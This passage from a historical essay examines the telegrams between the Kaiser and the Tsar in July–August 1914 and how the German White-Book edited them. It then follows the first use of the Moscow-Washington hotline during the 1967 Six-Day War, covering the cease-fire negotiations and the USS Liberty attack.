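| 9 | Tsar | 1 August, about 2 p.m. | 1 August, 2 p.m. | Asks for a guarantee that German mobilisation does not mean war |
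| 10 | Kaiser | 1 August, about 10:30 p.m. | None | Demands an immediate answer to the German ultimatum |

The first two telegrams crossed, as did the two of 31 July. The third and fourth probably crossed too. They were only fifty minutes apart after adjusting for the time difference, and the Tsar's thanks for a friendly telegram fit the Kaiser's first message better than his second.

The Tsar wrote first in two of the exchanges, but the hours printed in the White-Book in 1914 put the Kaiser first. In one exchange, the Tsar appears to take fourteen hours to reply. In the other, on 30 July, the Kaiser appears to warn the Tsar about mobilisation at one in the morning, and the Tsar appears to reply at lunchtime that he had decided on his measures days ago. *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* also puts the Kaiser's telegram of 30 July in the small hours, but the telegram's wording rules this out. The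 Kaiser refers to a "communication by you" about Russian mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, and the Tsar had not mentioned military measures under way until his own telegram of 1:20 that morning. Žukas's time of 3:30 p.m. is consistent with this. A careless clerk could have changed the Tsar's morning hours to afternoon ones, but the Kaiser's wrong hour is harder to explain.

### The first pair

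The German military representative in Russia suggested the Kaiser's first telegram, and Bethmann took up the idea on 28 July. Foreign Office officials drafted it, and the Kaiser changed the draft before it went out. In a covering note to the Kaiser, which historians found in the files after the war, Bethmann argued that if war came anyway, such a telegram would show Russia's guilt in the clearest light.

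The Kaiser first appealed to the common interest of monarchs. Serbs had murdered their own king eleven years earlier and had now helped to kill an archduke, he argued, so all sovereigns had an interest in seeing the guilty punished. He then promised that he was "exerting my utmost influence" to bring Austria-Hungary to an understanding with Russia. The White-Book dates the message 10:45 p.m. on 28 July, probably the hour of the draft. Half an hour earlier, his chancellor, Bethmann, had sent Vienna a weakened version of the Kaiser's Halt in Belgrade proposal. The Kaiser may well have meant his promise, but Bethmann knew how little influence Germany was exerting.

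The Tsar's telegram began "Am glad you are back", since the Kaiser had just returned from his cruise. The Tsar wrote that he shared his country's indignation and expected soon to be "overwhelmed by the pressure forced upon me" and driven to measures that would lead to war. Harry Elmer Barnes, an American historian who in 1925 argued against Germany's sole guilt, took this as an admission that the Tsar could not control his own court and generals. A foreign ministry would probably not have let an ambassador say so, and the Kaiser learned from it how little time he had. But he approved his own message before seeing the Tsar's, so it did not respond to anything the Tsar had written.

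### The night the Tsar withdrew general mobilisation

Russia could order partial or general mobilisation. Partial mobilisation would call up the reserves in the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts, whose troops would fight Austria-Hungary. General mobilisation would add the St Petersburg, Vilna and Warsaw districts, which faced Germany. Sazonov, the foreign minister, had favoured partial mobilisation as a warning that Germany might tolerate. The generals disliked it because their railway timetables were designed to move the whole army. If they called up four districts and Germany then joined the war, the trains and depots for the rest would be in disorder.

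On 29 July the Tsar signed the papers for general mobilisation, though the ministers still had to countersign them and the army had to send the orders out. That afternoon the chief of the general staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, came straight from an audience with the Tsar and gave the German military attaché his word of honour that, up to three o'clock, Russia had not called up a single man or horse anywhere. The attaché had reports of reservists joining their units in Warsaw and Vilna, and he told Berlin that he regarded the conversation as an attempt to mislead him.

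Two pieces of news then persuaded Sazonov to side with the generals. Austro-Hungarian guns had shelled Belgrade, and the German ambassador, Count Pourtalès, brought him a warning from Bethmann that continued Russian mobilisation measures would force Germany to mobilise too. Sazonov took this as a threat and concluded that a European war was coming. The Tsar agreed by telephone to general mobilisation. By about nine in the evening an officer had taken the order to the central telegraph office in St Petersburg, and the operators were ready to send it to every district.

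At about that time, the Kaiser's 6:30 p.m. telegram reached the Tsar. He telephoned Yanushkevich and the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, and told them to stop the general mobilisation. Žukas, following Christopher Clark, puts this countermand twenty minutes after the telegram arrived. The general staff called its officer back from the telegraph office and, around midnight, sent out the order for partial mobilisation instead. The Tsar had overruled his foreign minister, war minister and chief of staff because of the Kaiser's telegram.

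The telegram offered the Tsar little. The Kaiser refused to call Austria-Hungary's war ignoble, proposed that Russia remain a spectator, and recommended direct talks between St Petersburg and Vienna. But he also wrote that Russian military measures would "jeopardize my position as mediator". This line probably swayed the Tsar, because ongoing mediation gave him a reason to wait that he could present to his ministers.

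Evidence from the time supports the view that the Kaiser's words influenced the Tsar. On 30 July the attaché telegraphed a report of his conversation the previous day with Prince Trubetskoy, who had made sure the Tsar received a telegram from the Kaiser at once. Trubetskoy said the telegram had made a deep impression on the Tsar, but the mobilization order against Austria-Hungary had already gone out and Sazonov had convinced the Tsar that he could no longer retreat from it. The German Foreign Office printed this report to show Russian obstinacy, without knowing that the Tsar had withdrawn a much larger order.

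The countermand lasted less than a day. On the morning of 30 July Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich telephoned the Tsar to change his mind, but he refused to discuss it. Sazonov then obtained an audience and argued that Germany had rebuffed all of Russia's peace efforts and that Russia had to prepare for war. Žukas writes that the Tsar gave way by midday, but according to the Russian foreign ministry's diary, the audience began at three in the afternoon and the Tsar yielded after about an hour. The orders went out at about six. Yanushkevich reportedly promised to put his telephone out of action so that nobody could reach him with a second countermand.

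The Tsar never told the Kaiser that his telegram had worked. Nicholas's next message did not mention the withdrawn order. If he had written that he had stopped general mobilisation that evening for the sake of the Kaiser's mediation, Wilhelm would have had proof that the exchange was producing something, and an argument to use in Vienna. But Nicholas would also have had to admit that Russia had been within minutes of mobilising against Germany, which may be why he kept quiet.

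### The Hague proposal

At 8:20 p.m., shortly before he withdrew the order, the Tsar sent the Kaiser a brief telegram with a complaint and a proposal. (Žukas puts the reversal first, which is hard to reconcile with the Kaiser's telegram arriving at about nine.) He complained that the Kaiser's message had been "conciliatory and friendly", while Pourtalès had spoken that day "in a very different tone". Leaders who write to each other directly can notice when a government is sending conflicting messages, as the Tsar did within hours.

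Nicholas then proposed submitting the Austro-Serbian dispute to the international court of arbitration at The Hague, which had come out of the peace conference he called in 1899. Serbia had already ended its 25 July reply to the ultimatum with an offer to accept a decision by the Hague court or the great powers.

The Kaiser put one exclamation mark beside the word "Hague" and two beside the complaint. Bethmann telegraphed Pourtalès at once to explain away the difference in tone, and told him that the Hague was of course out of the question in this case. The Kaiser himself replied the next afternoon. He addressed the complaint but did not mention the court.

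Even if Berlin had accepted the proposal, it would probably not have stopped the war. Arbitration needed the consent of both parties, Austria-Hungary had already refused to let anyone else judge its demands, and the court would have needed months. But the proposal would have given the Kaiser something to take to Vienna, and Germany could have answered politely with little risk because the proposal was so weak. Instead, the German government ignored it, which left an embarrassing record.

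The White-Book omits this telegram, and its version of the Kaiser's reply suggests that the omission was deliberate. In the English original, the Kaiser thanks the Tsar for his telegram and insists that his ambassador's language could not have contradicted his own. The White-Book's version of August 1914 leaves out both sentences and opens with the ambassador's instructions to warn Russia about mobilisation. The missing sentences would have led readers to ask which telegram the Kaiser was answering.

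The compilers probably left out the Tsar's telegram on purpose, since it was the only one in which either emperor suggested a court. They may have translated an early draft of the Kaiser's first telegram, which could explain why their text lacks the sentence claiming that politics plays no part in the matter. But a German draft would not explain why a whole telegram from the Tsar is missing. The Russian government published that telegram in January 1915, and Allied writers used it to argue that Germany had hidden a peace offer.

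### "Decided five days ago"

At 1:20 a.m. on 30 July the Tsar wrote again to thank the Kaiser for his quick answer and to say that he was sending General Tatishchev, his personal representative at the German court, with instructions. He added that the military measures now in force had been "decided five days ago" as a defence against Austria-Hungary's preparations. He hoped that these measures would not interfere with the mediation.

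The date was accurate, since the Tsar had approved partial mobilisation in principle on 25 July, to be ordered if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. He ordered it on 29 July. The Kaiser read the sentence as a confession that Russia had been mobilising for five days. He wrote in the margin that the Tsar had asked for his help while secretly mobilising behind his back, that the request was a manoeuvre to gain time, and that his own mediation was over. In a longer note on a report from Pourtalès, he asked why the Tsar had appealed to him without mentioning the order, and guessed that Nicholas had wanted to calm his conscience.

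Wilhelm was in no mood to read charitably that day, having just learned of Grey's warning to Lichnowsky. In the same note he attacked Britain, accusing it of having planned with Russia and France to destroy Germany. He wanted German agents to incite the Muslim world against the British, so that Britain would at least lose India.

His suspicion had some basis. Russia had begun preparatory measures on 26 July, including some along the German frontier. The telegrams in the White-Book mention manoeuvres broken off near St Petersburg, cadets promoted to officers months early, and a state of war in the fortress town of Kovno. These measures fell short of mobilisation but shortened the time it would take. On 30 July the German military representative at the Tsar's court thought that the Russians had mobilised out of anxiety and without aggressive intentions.

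In his interwar study of the war's origins, the American historian Sidney Fay argued that news of Russian preparations angered the Kaiser because he believed he was mediating sincerely. This is plausible, and it shows a drawback of the direct exchange. A diplomat would have had to explain which measures the Tsar had approved, when he had approved them and when they had taken effect, and the German ambassador could have asked about anything unclear. The Tsar put all of it into one sentence, in a foreign language, at one in the morning. The Kaiser had no one beside him who could explain the sentence, and he did not ask the Tsar.

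Bethmann drafted the answer. He told the Kaiser that the telegram would be an especially important document for history, and advised him not to declare his mediation over while Vienna's decision was outstanding. The Kaiser accepted the second point, and "My work is at an end" became a statement that his role as mediator would be "endangered if not ruined". He also wrote that the whole weight of the decision lay on the Tsar, who would "have to bear the responsibility for Peace or War".

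He sent this at 3:30 p.m., which was half past four in St Petersburg. By then Sazonov had already won his argument.

### The solemn word

On 31 July the two emperors wrote to each other at about two in the afternoon. The Kaiser recalled that his dying grandfather had urged him to maintain the friendship with Russia, and that he had stood by Russia in its last war, against Japan. He wrote that peace was still possible if Russia stopped the measures that threatened Germany and Austria-Hungary. He did not mention a deadline or a penalty, although his government had that day announced an imminent danger of war and was about to send Russia its twelve-hour ultimatum.

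The Tsar thanked the Kaiser for a mediation that was beginning to give hope. He wrote that it was "technically impossible" to stop the military preparations, but that his troops would take no provocative action while the negotiations with Austria-Hungary continued. "I give you my solemn word for this", he added. He mentioned only "our military preparations", although his officials had posted the order for general mobilisation in the streets that morning. Helfferich, the German polemicist, saw this as a trick that spared the Tsar from justifying a measure aimed at Germany. The phrase was evasive, but it can hardly have deceived anyone in Berlin, where official news of the order had arrived before the telegram.

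The promise was not binding, and the Germans had recently received two Russian words of honour. Sukhomlinov gave his on 27 July, swearing that nobody had issued an order to mobilise, and Yanushkevich gave his on 29 July. Both statements were probably true when made, but the attachés in St Petersburg had learned to discount them.

When Pourtalès delivered the ultimatum at midnight, a few hours later, Sazonov urged him to draw Berlin's attention to the Tsar's promise, which he said should satisfy Germany about Russia's intentions. The Tsar had bound himself only for as long as there was a prospect of settling the dispute over Serbia, so Pourtalès asked whether Russia would keep the peace if it reached no agreement with Austria-Hungary. When Sazonov could not say yes, Pourtalès replied that nobody could then blame Germany for refusing to let Russia get further ahead in its mobilisation.

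The Tsar and the Kaiser were both being reasonable. The Tsar could sincerely promise not to attack that week, but the German generals feared what Russia could do three weeks later, once its whole army was on the frontier and the talks had ended. This was a commitment problem, and only a halt to the mobilisation could have solved it.

### A telegram after the declaration of war

Germany's ultimatum told Russia that Germany would mobilise unless Russia stopped all its measures within twelve hours. The note sent to Paris at the same time added that mobilisation inevitably meant war. Leaving this out of the ultimatum misled the Tsar, who could take German mobilisation for the same kind of precaution as his own. The White-Book prints both notes. It also claims that Pourtalès had instructions on 26 July to give the Russians this warning, in which case Sazonov had reason to know.

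The Tsar's telegram of 1 August reached Berlin at about two in the afternoon. Nicholas wrote that he understood the Kaiser was obliged to mobilise, but he asked for the same guarantee he had given, "that these measures do not mean war", and for negotiations to continue. The German government had already sent the declaration of war to Pourtalès, its ambassador in St Petersburg, at 12:52 p.m. The Kaiser ordered mobilisation at five, and Pourtalès handed the declaration to Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, at about seven, Russian time.

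At 9:45 that evening Bethmann gave the Kaiser a reply to the Tsar, which was handed in at the telegraph office at about half past ten, Berlin time. Russia and Germany had by then been at war for more than four hours, but the telegram did not mention the declaration of war. The Kaiser wrote that he had received no answer to his ultimatum and had therefore had to mobilise. He said that only an "affirmative clear and unmistakable answer" could avoid endless misery, and that he could not discuss the Tsar's telegram until it came. He also asked the Tsar to order his troops not to cross the frontier.

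Sazonov telephoned Pourtalès to ask how the Kaiser could make such a request after declaring war. The ambassador, who was packing to leave, supposed that the telegram must date from the previous evening. The true explanation is uncertain. Pourtalès's report that he had delivered the declaration never reached Berlin, so Bethmann may have thought there was still time for Russia to yield. A nationalist pamphlet written during the war accused Bethmann of trying to have the mobilisation cancelled that evening, which would fit this explanation. He may also have wanted to add a last document to the record. The Kaiser was distracted by the supposed British offer of French neutrality.

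The Kaiser's telegram was useful to the White-Book, which prints it directly after the Tsar's as his reply "to this" and gives no hour, though it gives one for each of his other telegrams. Mobilisation and the instruction to declare war come later in its account, so a reader would naturally conclude that the Kaiser made a final appeal in the afternoon, heard nothing, and then went to war. A careful reader could have seen that this order was wrong, because the Kaiser says in the telegram that he has already mobilised, and the White-Book dates the mobilisation to five o'clock.

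### An attempt at peace, or an alibi?

The wording of the telegrams does not show their purpose, because a ruler would write that he wanted peace whether he meant it or was preparing to defend himself against blame for a war. Historians have therefore looked at the drafts and at what the senders did on the same days.

The case that the telegrams were meant as an alibi rests mostly on Bethmann. He recommended the first telegram partly because it would incriminate Russia, and he thought of the telegram of 30 July as a historical document. Within days, his ministry published the exchange with a cut and in a misleading order. On the evening of 30 July he wrote to his ambassador in Vienna that if Austria-Hungary refused everything, Germany could hardly shift the guilt for the war on to Russia. He explained that the Kaiser had agreed to mediate because a refusal would have raised an irrefutable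 suspicion that Germany wanted war. Fritz Fischer, whose *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961) reopened the question of German responsibility, called the Kaiser's efforts a theatrical performance. John Röhl, the Kaiser's biographer, also treats the telegrams as a deliberate attempt to cast Germany as Russia's victim.

The same letter to Vienna contains an urgent plea to accept Grey's proposal, and the advice of 30 July kept the mediation formally alive when the Kaiser wanted to end it. Bethmann wanted the telegrams to help keep the peace if Russia backed down and to show that Russia had refused if it did not. His desire for a good record does not prove that he wanted war, but it made him less careful about whether the promises in the telegrams were true.

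The Kaiser's letter to Jagow on 28 July makes his first offer to the Tsar look sincere. His sincerity ended on 30 July, when he read that Russia's military measures were five days old. The evidence of good faith is strongest for the Tsar, who stopped his army's most important order because of a telegram. Luigi Albertini, the Italian historian who wrote the fullest account of the July crisis, concluded that the Tsar looked for a way out until the last days but was too weak to hold to it.

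Most recent historians give the telegrams a minor role. According to Žukas, Clark describes them as signals between monarchs that both foreign ministries had vetted, and that could delay decisions but not change either power's position. Otte similarly thinks the emperors were conveying their governments' policies. William Mulligan's *The Origins of the First World War* (2010) plays the exchange down or omits it. Gordon Martel is closer to the older suspicion and thinks Bethmann mainly wanted Russia to look like the aggressor. Gerd Krumeich, however, thinks the Kaiser's first telegram marked a real turn in German policy, when Berlin began to consider restraining its ally.

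Sean McMeekin, who puts more of the blame on Russia, argues that the emperors might have averted the war if their power had been as absolute in practice as it was on paper. On the night of 29 July, Nicholas did have the power to stop the order for general mobilization with one telephone call. The next afternoon, he gave way to Sazonov and approved it. Sazonov was in the room with him, while the Kaiser's latest telegram had not yet left Berlin.

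## The hotline's first use: cease-fire talks and the USS Liberty, 5–8 June 1967

Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields on 5 June 1967, after three weeks in which Egypt had expelled UN peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula, massed troops there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Jordan and Syria joined the war on Egypt's side within hours.

Either superpower could have been drawn in. Egypt and Syria were client states of the Soviet Union, which armed and backed them but did not command them. The United States had no alliance treaty with Israel but had supported the country since its founding. McGeorge Bundy, whom Johnson called back to government that day, recalled that the president's advisers worried mainly about what they would face if Israel were losing.

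Johnson and Kosygin did not use the hotline in the weeks before the war. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, found that the two leaders wrote to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels on 27 and 28 May, and that Kosygin did not answer Johnson's appeal for parallel action. Once the fighting began, they sent thirteen hotline messages in four days. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reproduces the State Department's edition of the messages, including the times staff typed on them. The table uses Washington time, which was seven hours behind Moscow.

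| Date | Sender | Sent | Received | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Kosygin | 7:47 a.m. | 7:59 a.m. | Asks the United States to influence Israel to stop |
| 5 June | White House | 8:15 a.m. | 8:33 a.m. | Repeats an earlier telegram to the Soviet foreign minister |
| 5 June | Johnson | 8:57 a.m. | 8:59 a.m. | Agrees that the fighting must end |
| 6 June | Kosygin | 5:34 a.m. | 5:43 a.m. | Wants a cease-fire with withdrawal |
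| 6 June | Johnson | 10:21 a.m. | 10:43 a.m. | Offers a cease-fire with withdrawal, on American wording |
| 6 June | Kosygin | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 p.m. | Has instructed his ambassador and wants withdrawal |
| 6 June | Johnson | 8:23 p.m. | 8:28 p.m. | Reports that the Security Council has voted for a simple cease-fire |
| 7 June | Kosygin | 8:18 a.m. | 8:23 a.m. | Complains that Israel is ignoring the vote |
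| 7 June | Johnson | 11:18 a.m. | 11:25 a.m. | Agrees to another Council meeting |
| 8 June | Kosygin | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 a.m. | Demands Israeli withdrawal |
| 8 June | Johnson | 11:17 a.m. | 11:24 a.m. | Explains why American aircraft are flying towards Egypt |
| 8 June | Johnson | 12:01 p.m. | 12:05 p.m. | Answers the demand for withdrawal |
| 8 June | Kosygin | 12:20 p.m. | 12:23 p.m. | Has told the Egyptian president about the aircraft |

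Operators needed between two and 27 minutes to get a message across, and the median was seven. The leaders usually needed hours to answer.

### "Standing by the machine"

Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, telephoned Johnson with news of the war at about 4:30 a.m. At 5:25 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, sent a telegram to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, through the American embassy in Moscow. He wrote that the Americans were astonished, that the Israelis had assured them they would not start a war while diplomacy continued, and that the Security Council should end the fighting. Rusk had told Johnson privately that he guessed the Israelis had "kicked this off", but he did not want to wait for proof.

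At 7:57 McNamara telephoned the president, and a recording of the call survives. McNamara read out a first translation of Kosygin's message and the accompanying question of whether Johnson was in the room with the receiving machine. Johnson said he could be there in ten minutes and asked what the Soviets would want then. McNamara did not know. Johnson thought Rusk's telegram had already covered Kosygin's point, but McNamara had not seen the telegram.

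The Russian text began by asking whether the president was "standing by the machine". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington during the war and attended most of the meetings about the hotline. In 1968 he went through the messages with Nathaniel Davis of the National Security Council staff. According to Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thompson remembered that the Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would arrive and would not begin the exchange until he was there. The planners of 1963 had chosen text partly so that leaders could take their time, but Kosygin at first treated the line more like a telephone call.

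The White House sent Rusk's telegram again at 8:15, this time over the hotline. The embassy's report that it had delivered the original to Gromyko did not reach Washington until 9:34, four hours after Rusk had sent the telegram.

Johnson reached the Situation Room, the White House crisis centre, at 8:17. Rusk drafted a reply by hand, Rostow revised it, and Johnson approved it at 8:47. Operators sent the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) ten minutes later. In it, Johnson agreed that the great powers had a duty to end the fighting quickly and promised to use all American influence to do so. He had relied on a rough translation of Kosygin's message because the official one was not ready until 10:08.

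This first exchange committed neither government to much, and neither leader promised to stay out of the war. Rusk's claim that the Israelis had acted against their assurances mattered because Gromyko had hinted in May that Washington and Israel were working together. But the claim could not disprove this, since a government that had secretly approved the attack would have written the same thing. By the next morning the Soviet press was accusing the United States of taking part in the aggression. The messages did tell each leader that the other was asking for the fighting to stop.

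Later in life, McNamara told a livelier story in an interview that George Washington University has published. He recalled that the duty general rang him at about 7:15 because the line ended in the Pentagon, and that he told the general to spend a few thousand dollars from the military budget on extending it to the White House. He said he then had the sleeping president woken, and Johnson swore at him. According to the presidential library's note on Kosygin's *Original hotline message* (1967), Johnson had been awake for hours by then, and the president's daily diary puts the call at 7:57. McNamara also told Johnson in that call that there was already "a hook-up" in the Situation Room. Technicians may have patched the line through just before he rang, or the story may have become more dramatic as he retold it. The military later installed a permanent extra terminal in the basement of the East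 Wing.

Smaller differences between the sources arise because they record different moments. McNamara was reading the message aloud two minutes before its official time of receipt, perhaps because that time marks the end of the transmission or because the clocks disagreed. Rostow remembered hearing that "MOLINK was up" at either 7:58 or 8:07. The State Department dates Kosygin's 8 June message about withdrawal to 9:48, when the Soviets sent it, while the presidential library's copy, Kosygin's *Hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/8/67, 10.31 AM* (1967), gives the time Johnson received it.

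### "Comrade Kosygin"

The American operators did not know how to address a Soviet premier, so they asked the Moscow operators over the hotline. The Moscow operators replied "Comrade Kosygin", as they would have addressed him themselves, and the Americans used it. The greeting was unexpected from an American president because "comrade" was how communists addressed each other.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, was at the Moscow end that day. He later told Thompson that the greeting had startled him and that the Soviets had wondered whether Johnson was joking or making fun of them. Dobrynin, who knew the Americans well, guessed what had happened.

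The greeting appears to have been on the repeat of Rusk's telegram, not on Johnson's own first message as Thompson thought. An archival copy of the repeat is addressed "To Comrade Kosygin", while the copies of Johnson's reply are addressed to Chairman Kosygin. The slip did no harm, but it could have made a worse impression in Moscow if the Soviet ambassador, who understood Washington best, had not been there at the time. The 1963 agreement had specified the cable route and the cipher tapes, but not how the leaders should greet each other.

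### The cease-fire muddle of 6 June

The Security Council met on 5 June without agreeing on a resolution. A simple cease-fire would leave the armies where they stood, which increasingly suited Israel because its troops were advancing. The Soviet Union wanted a cease-fire with withdrawal, which would send the Israelis back behind the 1949 armistice lines. The United States was willing to include withdrawal but did not want a text that accepted Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran.

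On the evening of 5 June, Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, gave a draft to his Soviet counterpart, Nikolai Fedorenko. It called for an immediate cease-fire and prompt withdrawal, "without prejudice" to anyone's rights or claims. It also asked all sides to refrain from acts of force "regardless of their nature", which the Soviets read as an attempt to undo the blockade of the straits.

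Kosygin wrote at 5:34 the next morning to ask for American support for a cease-fire with withdrawal that day. Johnson received the message at 5:50 and discussed it with his advisers for more than two hours. He approved a reply at 10:03, and operators sent it at 10:21. Johnson recommended Goldberg's draft, quoted its key paragraph, and claimed that it met Kosygin's points. He also complained about the Soviet press and Cairo's charge that American carrier aircraft had joined the Israeli attacks. He wrote that Kosygin could correct the Egyptians, "since you know where our carriers are". Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers since 2 June.

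By mid-morning on 6 June, both leaders had endorsed withdrawal in writing and differed only over two phrases. Kosygin took the rest of the day to answer, and the diplomats in New York did not wait for his reply.

Fedorenko met Goldberg that morning and asked for the withdrawal clause without the two phrases, then consulted Moscow. That afternoon, Goldberg wanted an explicit understanding that the resolution would open the straits, and Fedorenko would not give one. Goldberg tried a cease-fire with "steps toward withdrawal", which Fedorenko also disliked. Fedorenko then suggested returning to a plain cease-fire that the Council's Danish president, Hans Tabor, had drafted earlier. Goldberg offered a version that called for a cease-fire "as a first step" and did not mention withdrawal. They referred it to their governments, and shortly after 5:15 the White House received confirmation from New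 York that they had agreed.

At 6:07 Kosygin finally replied that he had considered Johnson's proposals and had sent the necessary instructions to the Soviet representative. He hoped Johnson would instruct Goldberg likewise, so that the Council could adopt a resolution that day. The resolution would be on ending military action "with the withdrawal of troops behind the armistice line", a demand his ambassador had given up an hour earlier.

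Thompson remembered that the people in the Situation Room were elated, and surprised at what Fedorenko had done. Some guessed that he would be in trouble. They discussed whether to stand by the president's offer of that morning, and everyone preferred to take advantage of the agreement in New York instead. By the time Johnson's answer went out at 8:23, the Council had unanimously adopted the simple cease-fire as Resolution 233. Johnson told Kosygin, without mentioning withdrawal, that their ambassadors had agreed to a very short resolution and that he had authorised the American vote.

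Thompson said that Kosygin had taken more than eight hours to reply, a figure that counts from when Johnson approved his message. Kosygin answered seven hours and 24 minutes after that message arrived in Moscow, and the two transmissions together took 25 minutes. Kosygin's message left Moscow after one in the morning local time.

Simon and Simon think it safe to assume that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, decided on most or all of the hotline messages together, since it was in session throughout the war. A committee had to read Johnson's letter in translation and agree on an answer, and Johnson's side had taken four and a half hours over the previous message. Davis wrote from Washington that afternoon that the Soviets had a "genuine disadvantage" because their communications were slower and more distant. Goldberg could telephone the White House, while Fedorenko needed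 instructions from a capital seven time zones away. Davis added that the Soviets kept adjusting their position to events on the battlefield, but too late.

It is less clear whether Fedorenko exceeded his instructions. The Americans suspected that he had, but he had agreed to refer the final wording to his government before confirming it. One office in Moscow may have cleared the simple cease-fire while the Politburo was approving a letter that assumed the earlier position. The next morning Kosygin quoted the resolution's words about a "first step" and demanded that Israel obey it, so Moscow had at least decided to accept it.

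The Soviets could probably have had a withdrawal clause if they had not delayed. Thompson said the Americans would have been prepared to accept one. At four that afternoon, before Fedorenko gave way, Rostow had told Johnson that a simple cease-fire might be the best answer if the Israelis moved fast enough and the Soviets became worried enough. He thought the United States could then use the new lines to negotiate a real peace instead of a return to the old armistice. By evening Johnson had quietly replaced the offer he made over the hotline at 10:21, without having to refuse anything.

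The withdrawal clause might not have led any troops to withdraw that week. Israel's representative at the UN had warned that his government would be "frigid" towards it, and Egypt at first refused even the simple cease-fire. But if the United States had voted for prompt withdrawal on the second day of the war, it would have found it harder to argue later that Israel could hold the territory until the Arabs made peace.

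Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for crisis negotiations, and that it loses much of its value when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it. The events of 6 June support the first conclusion. The second fits less well, because for part of the day ordinary diplomacy moved faster than the hotline, with the ambassadors in New York settling the text while the leaders' correspondence stood still. By the time each leader read the other's letter, the negotiation it described had moved on. A faster machine would have saved minutes. Kosygin would have gained more by sending a short message at noon accepting withdrawal on Johnson's wording, or even just saying that he needed until evening and asking Johnson to hold the offer open.

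### Complaints about the cease-fire

Most of the messages over the next two days were ordinary diplomacy. Four of Kosygin's six messages between 5 and 8 June were about what the Security Council should do. Simon and Simon take this as evidence that Moscow did not regard the line as a special instrument for emergencies.

On the morning of 7 June Kosygin wrote that Israel was ignoring the resolution and that the Council should meet again. The State Department's notes in *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that Rusk had a draft answer by 10:10 and that Johnson and his advisers revised it and sent it at 11:18. Johnson agreed to the meeting. He reported that Israel had said it would accept a cease-fire but that the Arab governments, except perhaps Jordan, had not made their position clear. He complained again about the false story about American aircraft, over which seven Arab countries had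 now broken off relations with the United States. Kosygin never used the hotline to answer that complaint.

Both sides kept the exchange private. On 7 June Rostow told Johnson that he had stressed to three journalists how important the president's part had been, without mentioning the hotline.

### The attack on the Liberty

At 8:03 a.m. on 8 June, Israeli jets that the crew could not identify began to strafe the USS Liberty, an American electronic intelligence ship, about thirteen nautical miles off the Sinai coast. About twenty minutes later three Israeli torpedo boats attacked, and a torpedo hit the starboard side. The attack killed 34 Americans. Survivors, officials and historians still dispute whether the Israelis knew the ship was American.

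The Liberty was not supposed to be there, because on the evening of 7 June the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered it to stay at least 100 nautical miles from the coasts of Israel, Egypt and Syria. The order was misrouted in the Defense Department's communications network and had still not reached the ship almost eleven hours later.

News of the attack travelled slowly too. According to *Memorandum for the Record*, a timeline written that afternoon by Brigadier General Charles Gettys of the Pentagon's command centre, European headquarters telephoned the centre at 9:11, more than an hour after the first strafing run (Gettys, 1967). At 9:50 Rostow told the president that a torpedo had hit the ship and that nobody knew who had fired it. Egypt had submarines and torpedo boats and had broken off relations with the United States two days before, and the Soviet Union had warships in the Mediterranean.

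The commander of the Sixth Fleet had already ordered the carriers America and Saratoga, at 8:50, to send eight armed attack aircraft with fighter cover to defend the Liberty. He expected them to take off at about 9:45 and arrive ninety minutes later. He declared the attacking forces hostile, and at 9:39 he authorised the pilots to use force "including destruction" if necessary. They were not to chase anyone towards land.

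The documents for that day, in the second part of Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, show why the flight was dangerous. Cairo had been telling the Arab world for two days that American carrier aircraft were bombing Egypt, and now armed aircraft from an American carrier were about to fly towards the Egyptian coast. Even an accurate report of the launch from a Soviet ship could have misled Moscow about its purpose. The Soviets were also under pressure to help Egypt in the air. That morning Rostow sent Johnson an intelligence report, parts of which are still secret. Rostow concluded from it that Kosygin had thought about sending more aircraft to Egypt on 6 June but was reluctant.

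At 10:15 Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington, Yuri Chernyakov, to tell him about the torpedo and say that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Half an hour later the Pentagon learned from the American attaché in Tel Aviv that the Israelis had admitted attacking the ship in error and sent "abject apologies". By then Washington had gone about an hour and a half without knowing who the attacker was. Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that the quick admission in itself might have avoided very serious consequences.

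Johnson's message to Kosygin left at 11:17 and reached Moscow seven minutes later. It was the only hotline exchange of the war that the Americans began. He wrote that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the Liberty in error, and that the Saratoga was sending aircraft to investigate, which was "the sole purpose" of the flight. He asked Kosygin to make sure the proper parties knew. He added that Chernyakov had the same information, but the matter was urgent.

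The message was out of date before Johnson's operators began to type it. The fleet had recalled its aircraft more than half an hour earlier, at 10:40, but the message's drafters apparently did not know. The message also described the flight as an investigation and left out that the pilots had set out with permission to destroy the attackers. If the planes had reached the Liberty while the torpedo boats were still there, Kosygin might have heard about an air battle soon after reading it. The message was accurate on the point that mattered most to him, that the planes were not going to attack Egypt.

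Kosygin answered in less than an hour, at 12:20, saying he had "immediately transmitted" the message to President Nasser of Egypt. Johnson could not easily have done that himself, because Egypt had broken off relations with the United States on 6 June. Kosygin's reply referred to a "Liberty type ship", as if the vessel were one of the thousands of Liberty cargo ships that American shipyards had built during the Second World War. Kohler telephoned Chernyakov at 12:45 to thank him and to explain that Liberty was the ship's name.

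Kosygin could reply much faster than on 6 June because the message did not require a policy decision. He only had to read a statement of fact and pass it on to a government that was already talking to his. Johnson answered Kosygin's separate demand for an Israeli withdrawal in another message at 12:01, so neither subject delayed the other.

When Rostow sent the president Kosygin's reply, he commented that avoiding the misreading of military moves was "one reason the link was created". Thompson agreed when he spoke to Davis the following year. He called it a very successful use of the hotline, and said that the Americans had used it "in the right way, to prevent a danger of war arising out of misunderstanding" and that it had made a big impression on the Russians.

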